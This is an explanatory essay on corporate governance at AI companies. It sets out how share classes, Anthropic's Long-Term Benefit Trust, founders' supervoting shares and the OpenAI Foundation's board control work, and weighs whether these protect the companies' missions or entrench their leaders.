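# Whether controlled ownership protects the missions of AI labs or entrenches their leaders

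## How shares, votes and board seats give control of an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that build large AI models. Both raise large sums from investors, and both say they exist for something besides profit. To support that claim, each lets a body other than its investors choose most or all of its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Both companies also limit who may buy and sell their shares.

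Supporters of controlled ownership think it keeps investors from pushing AI companies off their missions. Critics think it leaves the companies' leaders with no one who can dismiss them or find out what they are doing. Most of the disagreement depends on a few ideas from company law.

### Shares and votes

A share in an ordinary company gives its holder a claim on money and a vote. The holder gets part of any dividend, part of the price if someone buys the company, and part of whatever is left after creditors are paid if it closes. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors. By default, every share carries the same claim and the same vote, so a person with 10% of the shares gets 10% of the payouts and 10% of the votes.

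Companies can separate voting rights from economic rights. Delaware law governs Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the company in which OpenAI's investors hold shares, as it does most large American corporations. It lets a company's charter (its founding document) create share classes, groups of shares with their own voting and economic rights. Technology founders have often kept a class with ten votes a share and sold the public a class with one. Suppose the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares. They cast 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* that everyone else casts, so they have a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is above one eleventh (about 9.1%). With *k* votes a share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). A founder with ten votes a share can therefore sell nine tenths of the company and still outvote all the buyers combined.

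A charter can also separate votes from profits completely. Anthropic has shares with votes and no claim on profits, and Class N shares, held mainly by strategic partners, with a claim on profits and almost no votes. When the company listed, seven businesses, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, paid about $26.0 billion for Class N shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on closing the sale. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. The equal price is less surprising given that a Class N share generally becomes a voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Still, the sale shows that large investors will put billions into a company without asking for a say in who runs it.

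A company's cap table (short for capitalization table) lists who owns its shares, how many they own and of which class. The cap table is closed when the company decides who may become a shareholder.

### From shareholders to directors to the chief executive

Shareholders elect a company's directors rather than running it themselves. The directors appoint the chief executive, who hires nearly everyone else. A shareholder who dislikes how the company tests its models cannot order different tests, but can vote for different directors, who might then pressure or replace the chief executive.

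Under the usual method of electing directors, each shareholder casts all of their votes for each open seat, so a holder with 50.1% of the votes wins every seat and the other 49.9% can end up with no director. A charter can change this by reserving seats for one class of shares. The holder of that class fills those seats whatever the other shareholders want, even if it has invested no money. Both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this arrangement, so ownership percentages are a poor guide to who controls either company.

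A board has wide formal powers. By majority vote it can dismiss the chief executive, with or without cause, though the executive's contract may then require a payment. It sets executives' pay, approves budgets and large contracts, declares dividends, and issues new shares up to the number the charter allows. It can also stop the release of a product.

A board generally needs a shareholder vote to rewrite the charter, merge the company or sell substantially all of its assets. Delaware directors cannot remove a fellow director, since that power belongs mainly to whoever elects the seat. A director acting alone cannot give orders to anyone. Whatever the charter says, most directors work part-time and learn about the business largely from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so a board with the legal power to fire a chief executive may lack the facts to judge whether it should.

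Control of a company mostly means the power to choose a majority of its board. Whoever can change the rules on who chooses the board has even more control. At a company with an unusual charter, the clauses on amending it can therefore matter as much as the clauses on electing directors.

### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and courts have broadly read this as a duty to increase the value of the shares over time. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly,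 so that humanity benefits in the long run. OpenAI took the same legal form in 2025, with the nonprofit still in control, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

The Delaware statute requires directors to balance three interests but does not rank them or give them weights. Directors can easily meet this duty. They must inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and decide in a way that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board could hold back a profitable model for a year on safety grounds, or release it over the objections of its own safety staff, and a court would probably accept either decision as a balance of the three interests. The statute therefore allows directors to put the mission ahead of returns but hardly ever compels them to.

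Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests. Users, workers and members of the public cannot, even though some of those interests are theirs, and under the statute having such an interest does not mean that directors owe them a duty. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million are also enough, even if they make up less than 2%.

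The $2 million threshold for listed companies makes a large difference at this scale. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when it was private, so the 2% holding needed to sue was worth about $19 billion. At the listing price, $2 million buys roughly 24,100 shares. Going public therefore cut the value of the required holding by a factor of nearly ten thousand. OpenAI is still private, and at the $852 billion valuation that ABC News reported in June, the same right requires a holding of about $17 billion.

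At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the company's charter can require either.

The PBC form alone protects a mission only weakly, because the right to enforce the mission belongs to investors, and the form is supposed to give directors some independence from them. This is the best reason to add a body like the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, which can pick directors who care about the purpose, whereas a court would only ask whether a decision was defensible. Such a body is a mission guardian, meaning a self-appointed person or body able to override investors for the sake of the company's mission. The PBC statute does not determine whether a guardian will protect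 the mission.

### Private, listed and controlled companies

A private company sells shares to buyers it picks and, in the United States, does not have to publish its accounts. A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. A private company becomes listed through an initial public offering (IPO), which requires it to file a registration statement, normally on form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which gives prospective buyers the company's accounts, the risks it sees, its largest holders and its voting rules. After the listing, the company publishes quarterly and annual reports.

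A company planning to go public can first submit a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026, which gave it the option of listing once the SEC had finished its review. It filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, and the SEC cleared the share sale on 18 November. OpenAI has submitted only a confidential draft, so the public cannot see its accounts, the risks it would have to disclose to investors, or any description of its control structure that the draft may contain.

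American law requires a private company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting to the public once one class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 holders who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. This is one reason, unrelated to their missions, that private companies closely track who owns their shares.

At most large listed companies, no single holder has a majority, so a dissatisfied fund can gather allies and replace the board, and a rival can try to buy the whole company without the board's approval. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and it may opt out of some of the exchange's governance rules. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company in its S-1. A person who buys its shares on Nasdaq can see the share price,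 read the accounts and vote, but has no prospect of joining with other buyers to take over the board.

### What protects a leader, and from what

Three safeguards that debates about AI companies tend to group together as "governance structure" control different things. A transfer limit, which bars shareholders from selling or passing on shares without the company's consent, determines who can become an owner. Share classes determine how many votes each owner has. A trust or foundation's right to elect directors determines whether the owners can elect most of the board.

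A company can have any of these safeguards without the others. Ordinary start-ups often screen everyone who buys their shares, yet give investors full votes and board seats. A listed company can let anyone buy its shares but leave those buyers with too few votes to control it. An argument for one safeguard therefore does not justify another. The case for letting a trust pick Anthropic's directors, for example, is not by itself a reason to make employees get permission to sell their shares.

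Leaders may be protected from removal, because nobody who wants them gone has the votes, or from scrutiny, because nobody outside the company can see enough to judge them. Mark Zuckerberg is protected from removal but has little protection from scrutiny. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot replace its board, but the company publishes its results every quarter and outsiders examine them closely. The founder of a small start-up may be protected from scrutiny but not from removal, since its venture investors could dismiss the founder without the public ever learning why.

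Share classes and reserved board seats mostly affect who can remove a company's leaders. Transfer limits affect both removal and what people can learn about the company. They keep out buyers who might vote for change, limit the number of people with a right to information, and prevent an open market in which sceptics could bet against the company. The worry that investors will corrupt a mission concerns who can remove the leaders, so it may justify giving that power to trustees instead of investors. It does not obviously justify withholding information from anyone, and trustees need more information about the company than investors do if they are to use the power well.

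Critics fear entrenchment, which means that leaders are protected from removal regardless of their performance or conduct. A chief executive whom the board could legally dismiss but never would is entrenched in this sense. One whom investors cannot remove is not, as long as an informed and independent board would dismiss them for bad conduct.

### Where the companies stood in early December 2026

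Several different totals are reported for Anthropic's listing, and all are correct. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million voting shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing holders who sold shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The banks that ran the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price, which brought the total to $93.5 billion by 20 November. These totals exclude the $26.0 billion of Class N shares.

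SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, went public in June. It raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's sale was larger on either count, but at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the $93.5 billion bought only around 6% of the company.

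OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, saying that it expected the news to leak and had not decided on timing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the demands of safety work (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year, and OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, but investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

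| Company | Status, early December 2026 | Who elects the board | Raised at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | The Trust elects most directors; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of that vote in the hands of the co-founders' company | $81.3 billion at $83 a share; $93.5 billion with the banks' option |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential filing announced 8 June 2026; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Nothing yet |
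| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Shareholders; Musk held most of the votes before the listing | $75 billion; $85.7 billion with the banks' option |

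## The case that controlled ownership protects the mission

Investors paid about $119.5 billion for Anthropic shares in November 2026, counting the public sale and the Class N shares, and got almost no power over who runs the company. Anthropic had published its reasons for giving most of that power to someone else in 2023, when it launched the Trust. The outside lawyers who designed the Trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained the founders' thinking the same year. Together with the later case for founder control, the argument runs as follows:

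1. A company that builds powerful AI will sometimes have to choose between its investors' profits and the safety of people outside the company.
2. It cannot do without investors, because it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, and that takes a great deal of money.
3. Investors who can elect, remove and sue directors will push them to choose profit.
4. Laws and social norms do not yet make AI companies choose safety.
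5. So the decisive votes should belong to people who will put the mission first, either because they have no money at stake or because they founded the company to pursue it.

The 2023 documents support only trustees with no money at stake. Anthropic added the founders' share in 2026, and it needs a separate argument.

### When safety costs money

The first premise is about externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, so their interests affect the price. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model cannot bargain with the company that built the model. Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before, and thinks ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities grow.

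Anthropic also wrote that profit and public benefit are compatible in most day-to-day decisions, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in those. It created the Trust for extreme events, such as having to choose between releasing a model before competitors do and taking the time to test it for catastrophic risks or secure it against foreign governments.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a scenario in which the safety team asks for more tests before a launch, after the company has promised delivery and reserved computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a delay that lost a tenth of a quarter's sales would cost about $1.7 billion.

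It is less clear that Anthropic would accept the loss. Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and concluded that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Defenders can answer that a conflict may be rare but enormous. That is a fair reply, but it makes the Trust hard to test, because years without visible action could mean that the trustees are guarding against an event that has not happened yet or that they are doing nothing.

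### What investors do with their votes

Anthropic's 2023 account lists three ways directors answer to shareholders, all of which favour profit: shareholders elect and remove them, shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay them in shares.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) includes an example that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used to explain the purpose of a public benefit charter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to own a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit charter lets directors consider more than the price. But a determined bidder could still ask the shareholders to elect a new board that would accept the offer. At Anthropic this would fail, because the Trust elects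 most of the directors.

Investors have some reasons to want safety, but these are weaker than they look. A disaster would hurt the share price, and an index fund that owns part of nearly every large company would lose money if one company's AI damaged the others. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does, while they share in all the profit from a risky release that goes well. Many of the worst harms, such as deaths, would also barely appear in a fund's accounts. The third premise therefore seems right about incentives, even if particular investors are more public-spirited.

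The listing is weak evidence either way. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to mark the shares down. Anthropic sold them at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Olson's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (2026) reports that about $1.3 trillion had been expected a week earlier, and that a figure of $2 trillion had circulated some weeks before that. Nobody knows what ordinary shares would have fetched. The buyers may have accepted that the mission could cost them money, or assumed that it never would. In the second case, they will start to object when Anthropic first gives up a large profit.

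### Whether the law fills the gap

Morley and colleagues reported that the founders believed the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet limit AI companies. That claim was about 2023, and it becomes less true as governments act. But Axios noted in June 2026 that President Trump had still not issued an order that could require companies to share new models with regulators before release. Even under such an order, a company would have to decide how much to do for safety beyond the legal minimum.

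If the case depends on a gap in the law, it implies that special voting rights should end when the gap closes. Once every developer has to bear the costs of safety, there is less reason to deny shareholders ordinary votes. Neither of Anthropic's special shares is set to end for that reason. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Trust's share never expires, and the founders' share ends only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Defenders could say that the special rights should stay because a later government might repeal the law. That is a reason for caution about removing them, but it would justify keeping them forever, which the original argument did not.

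### Trustees with nothing to gain

Anthropic's trustees are supposed to influence the company through its directors' incentives. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. But a director who wants to keep a seat has to satisfy whoever fills it, and the trustees, who fill most of the seats, don't gain financially when the share price rises. Anthropic called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder" for this reason.

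Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as a way to help ensure that the company responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic has never promised to put safety above every other goal. Investors had more say under the 2023 arrangement. Most directors were to answer to the Trust as well as to shareholders, and recent investors got a board seat to fill so that they would be represented. Outside investors now cannot elect any director without the founders' agreement, a change that the 2023 argument does not explain.

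The Trust's designers took seriously the possibility that they had got it wrong. Anthropic called it an experiment and declined to recommend it to other companies. The trustees could at first fill one of five board seats, and later three. Anthropic phased in this power because it reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult and that its effects on outsiders grow as it matures.

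They also added a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that people rarely get something like this right on the first attempt. The required majority was to rise over time, as the company learned more and its technology became more dangerous. Morley and colleagues said openly that the failsafe protects shareholders from the trustees. So the Trust's own lawyers did not think that having no financial stake was enough to make someone trustworthy with control of the company.

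### The separate case for the founders

By Lichtenberg's account, each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, which were worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $4 billion. The case for trusting them with votes therefore has to rest on their commitment to the mission and their knowledge of the technology.

The clearest explanation of why Anthropic's founders wanted the extra votes comes second-hand from The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which cited two people familiar with the plan as saying the votes were meant to "help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure". The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. It also said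 that supporters of such shares usually argue that they let leaders plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that on the day of the listing Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start. That defends the founders' character, which matters a great deal if they are to have most of the votes, but it does not explain why they need a majority.

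Defenders of controlled ownership can point to three dangers to a lab's mission. An activist investor buys a small stake and then campaigns for other shareholders' votes, to win board seats or force a change such as spending less on safety testing. A hostile bidder tries to buy the company against the board's wishes. Ordinary shareholders may punish leaders who turn down revenue.

The Trust already keeps activists and bidders from winning a majority of the board. The founders' share adds control of the remaining seats and of general shareholder votes, such as a vote on a merger. It may also protect the Trust itself. If outside investors had enough votes to use the failsafe, they could end the Trust and then replace the board, but they would have great difficulty getting those votes without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote. This is probably the best argument for the founders'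 share, although on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust themselves.

The evidence on turning down revenue is mixed. Olson recounts that earlier in 2026, Amodei stood firm against the Pentagon in a dispute over its use of Anthropic's technology, while Sam Altman of OpenAI was more willing to give way. This supports the claim that Anthropic's founders will put principle ahead of a customer, but they did so before they had any extra votes. Defenders of controlled ownership can reply that Anthropic was private then and had chosen its own investors, whereas now anyone can buy shares. That seems reasonable, though no public shareholder has tested it yet.

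Unlike the ten-vote shares common at technology companies, the founders' share also lets the founders give away most of their other shares and keep control. Lichtenberg gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of Anthropic, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. After giving away 80% of their shares they would own about 2%, and they would need more than 49 votes a share to keep a majority. With ten-vote shares, the wish to stay in control would therefore be a reason to break the pledge, and the founders' share removes that reason.

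### Pressures that votes do not reach

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said in a statement quoted by AsiaOne that a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It did not name the plans. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, and if it kept that right in a listing, new shareholders could not vote the board out. Even so, OpenAI evidently expected a listing to make some things harder. Published results and a daily share price can worry leaders even when shareholders cannot remove them.

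OpenAI's history shows that employees and investors can overturn a board's decision without having votes. The board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving.

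Staff are hard to insulate from the share price. Anthropic can find five trustees with no financial stake in the company, but not the thousands of engineers it needs to build models. Employees who own shares lose money when a board delays a product, and they can leave for a competitor. Some will accept the loss because they believe in the mission. That belief may be the best protection a board has here, but voting rules cannot create it.

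Anthropic also needs capital, because it has promised to spend far more than it holds. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised roughly another $118 billion before costs, including the sale of Class N shares. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. The company must cover the difference from sales or new money, and investors with no votes can still decline to buy its next shares. In the autumn, weak demand made OpenAI settle for a smaller fundraising at a lower valuation.

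Defenders can fairly reply that, in the short term, Anthropic could survive a delay that would ruin a smaller company, because it has so much money in hand and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. A board's right to pause a launch means little if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma suggests that boards check this by asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch.

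Suppliers have similar power over Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which own Class N shares, provide computing power that Anthropic cannot work without, and Google also sells a rival model. Olson notes that Anthropic already pays more for computing than OpenAI does, and that in the latest quarter its computing costs grew faster than its revenue for the first time. A supplier that raises prices or delivers late can affect which models Anthropic trains and when. Anthropic can reduce this danger by using several suppliers, but not by taking away their votes.

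Voting control is still useful because investors with enough votes can replace the people who make the decisions, while lenders, suppliers and staff can usually only make a decision harder to carry out. A committed board can go ahead despite their opposition, but the OpenAI case suggests that doing so may sometimes destroy the company if most of the staff are ready to leave.

Competitive pressure is the hardest for this argument to account for, because the second premise makes staying competitive part of the mission. Trustees who believe that Anthropic must lead in technology to lead on safety have reason to fear a delay even if they own no shares. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in ABC News' November report whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

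Anthropic has one rule aimed at this problem. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it judges dangerous models, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the assessment, as Sharma explains. The trustees can therefore directly veto the assessment in a case where the company is most likely to use competition as an excuse. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets these approvals before it goes ahead.

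## The case that controlled ownership entrenches the leaders

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped select the Trust's first trustees. The trustees choose most of the directors, and the directors decide whether Dario Amodei, one of the founders, stays on as chief executive. Critics of controlled ownership object that the leaders answer to people they helped pick. They argue that leaders' good intentions aren't enough, and that if a company takes away its investors' power to dismiss its leaders, it must give that power to someone else who is able and willing to use it.

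### What the threat of dismissal does

A board's power to fire executives can affect their behavior even if the board seldom uses it. Executives have a reason to avoid cover-ups, wasteful acquisitions and years of poor results if they expect the owners to object. Entrenched executives can keep their jobs despite all of these. Even a conscientious leader may stop being the right person for the job, and if that leader is entrenched, nobody else can replace them.

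Leaders whom nobody can vote out may still behave well if they own enough of the company to suffer from their own mistakes. Suppose a controlling group owns a fraction *e* of the shares and is considering an action that would cost the company *C* and bring the group a private benefit *B*, such as money, fame, a favourite project or staying in office. The group bears only *eC* of the cost, so it gains whenever *B* is greater than *eC*. With half the shares, it would accept up to $2 of damage to the company for each $1 of private benefit. It would accept up to $10 with the roughly 10% that Anthropic's founders own together, and up to $50 with the 2% that their pledged gifts would leave them.

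The founders' small stake lets them be generous without losing control, but it also means their own mistakes would cost them less. The same is true of good decisions that cost the company money. A safety delay that cost the company $1 billion would cost a group with 2% only $20 million. A small stake frees leaders to follow their own judgement, so its effect depends on how good that judgement is.

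Entrenchment may also get worse with time. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founders' extra votes become harder to defend as a company ages. A founder may know the business better than anyone when it goes public, but the market changes and the founder's skills may not keep up. The founder also has personal reasons to keep the extra votes, even if giving them up would help the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

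Anthropic's founders' share has no such date. However, Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among the public's votes. Public shareholders could then decide the matter, but only when the founders are divided.

### A mission that can justify almost anything

An executive with a broad public mission can explain a bad year by saying the company gave up money for the public good. Critics think this makes a protected leader even harder to hold to account.

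The fullest version of the argument is about companies in general. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) criticised the idea that corporate leaders should look after everyone their company affects, including workers, customers and local communities. They shared the concern for these groups but objected that the idea's supporters leave hard questions to the leaders, such as which groups count and how much profit to give up for each. Leaders' pay and careers still depend largely on shareholder value, so Bebchuk and Tallarita expected the other groups to gain little. They also expected executives to perform worse once shareholders had less power over them.

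Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence included a 2019 statement in which members of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to "deliver value" to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They surveyed the companies that joined and found that most of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards for approval before or afterwards, which suggests they didn't think they were changing the company's purpose. The companies' governance guidelines mostly continued to put shareholders first. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) added that leaders often use promises like these to persuade large investors to accept arrangements that protect management from those investors.

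Only part of this applies to Anthropic, because its trustees have less reason than ordinary directors to favour profit. But the warning about poor performance applies more strongly, since Anthropic's shareholders have much less power than those of a typical large company.

The breadth of the mission is also a problem. Anthropic's original 2021 charter promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), while the present one refers to humanity's long-term benefit. It is hard to think of a model release decision that one wording would permit and the other forbid. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, it will lose to rivals if it fails, and it won't slow down alone. Someone who thinks that plan reckless and someone who thinks it necessary could both appeal to the charter. Thompson (2026),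 in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government.

Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation more freedom than directors of a traditional one. In July 2026, the state's Court of Chancery confirmed in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of a public benefit corporation need not focus solely on shareholders' wealth. Gadinis (2026) cites the case as part of what shields Anthropic's board from the market. Critics could cite it to argue that shareholders have lost the one standard by which they could judge the board.

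Narrower promises would help. Gadinis points out that Anthropic has made some, including a policy against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it upheld during its clash with the federal government. Outsiders can check whether the company has broken a rule like that. But Anthropic wrote the rule itself, so the check works only as long as the company leaves it in place.

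### The worry that guardians do too little

People who mainly care about AI safety fear that the mission guardians who gained power over the company won't use that power. They don't much mind if investors lose votes.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this the standard critique and explain why guardians might yield to pressure. A company can reward managers for profit because profit is easy to measure, but nobody can write a bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, so guardians gain nothing by resisting. Investors, large technology partners, founders and staff paid in shares may all want the product released. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians could do too little, but think they could also do too much and damage their own cause.

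Roberto Tallarita applied the critique to OpenAI in a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* essay, which Fried and Reiter quote. He wrote that because AI needs so much investment, even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". In November 2026, he and Frazier discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

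Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned. In *The Economist* in 2024, they argued that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with profit, and that governments have to step in. They had an obvious interest in blaming the structure rather than their own handling of the dismissal. Still, they had more formal power over a chief executive than most critics will ever have, and it was not enough to keep him from returning.

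*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) offers similar evidence by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent company is an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three claim to be building AI for humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all put financial interest first whenever the two conflict. If so, the special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may have made little difference, or they may help but not enough to outweigh the need for capital that all three companies share.

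"Any conflict" also seems too strong. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had suitable safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", in the words of the founders' letter in its prospectus. That is the company's own account, in a document meant to sell shares, but the delay was public. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders can restrain themselves than that the Trust could restrain them.

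### Removal, capture and secrecy

Critics who call an AI company unaccountable may mean that nobody can remove its leaders, that the leaders have gained control of their overseers, or that outsiders can't see what the company does. These are separate charges, and each needs its own evidence.

The evidence on whether the leaders can be removed is mostly in the voting rules. Anthropic concedes in its S-1, as Lichtenberg quotes it, that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote or the election of directors. But the Trust can elect four of the seven directors, and four directors are enough to dismiss Amodei. To show that nobody can remove him, a critic would have to show that the founders could stop the Trust's directors from dismissing him or reverse the dismissal afterwards.

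Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust gives this criticism some support. Safety-minded critics once feared that a few large investors would gather enough votes to use the failsafe against the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the danger now also comes from the people the Trust is supposed to oversee. Employees might not do much to check the founders either, given how OpenAI's staff rallied to Altman. Much would then depend on how large a majority is required and whether the founders could assemble it before a dismissal took effect.

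The removal charge also weakens as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, so the structure protects the current founders more than it protects later managers.

Capture is harder to prove, because independent and captured overseers can look alike for years. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the Trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic calls the Trust an independent body and says that the Trust itself appointed the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke as a member in June 2026. That leaves open who suggested him and whether the trustees would have chosen someone the founders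 disliked.

The best evidence against capture would be trustees or directors overruling management, for example by appointing a director over the founders' objections or blocking a launch that the chief executive wanted. Evidence for capture would include trustees leaving after arguments with management, or agreements that limit whom they may appoint. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the LessWrong forum, loops (2026) raised the second possibility. Anthropic's charter implied that the Trust had signed a voting agreement, which was not public, and loops pointed out that it might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. This was a guess about an unseen document, so it is a reason to ask for the document but not evidence of capture.

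According to the same post, Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter generally let the chief executive break a tie. For about five months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others, although the trustees had the power to fill the seat. The delay may have been innocent, since finding a director who is both qualified and free of conflicts of interest takes time. But trustees who saw their majority as the last defence against a dangerous decision would surely have hurried.

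The charge of capture at OpenAI rests on overlapping board seats. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Both can raise concerns, but they can't outvote the other directors.

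To support the charge of secrecy, critics need cases in which a company knew something important and outsiders learned of it late or by accident. Gadinis thinks secrecy is Anthropic's weakest point, and he lists corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before anyone else. Public benefit corporations have fewer filing duties than many people assume. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't have to send the tax authorities the yearly public documents that a nonprofit must, and that its early charters became easy to find because an outsider, Zach Stein-Perlman, got them from the state of Delaware and shared them. Anthropic has had to publish much more since it listed its shares, though mainly about its finances.

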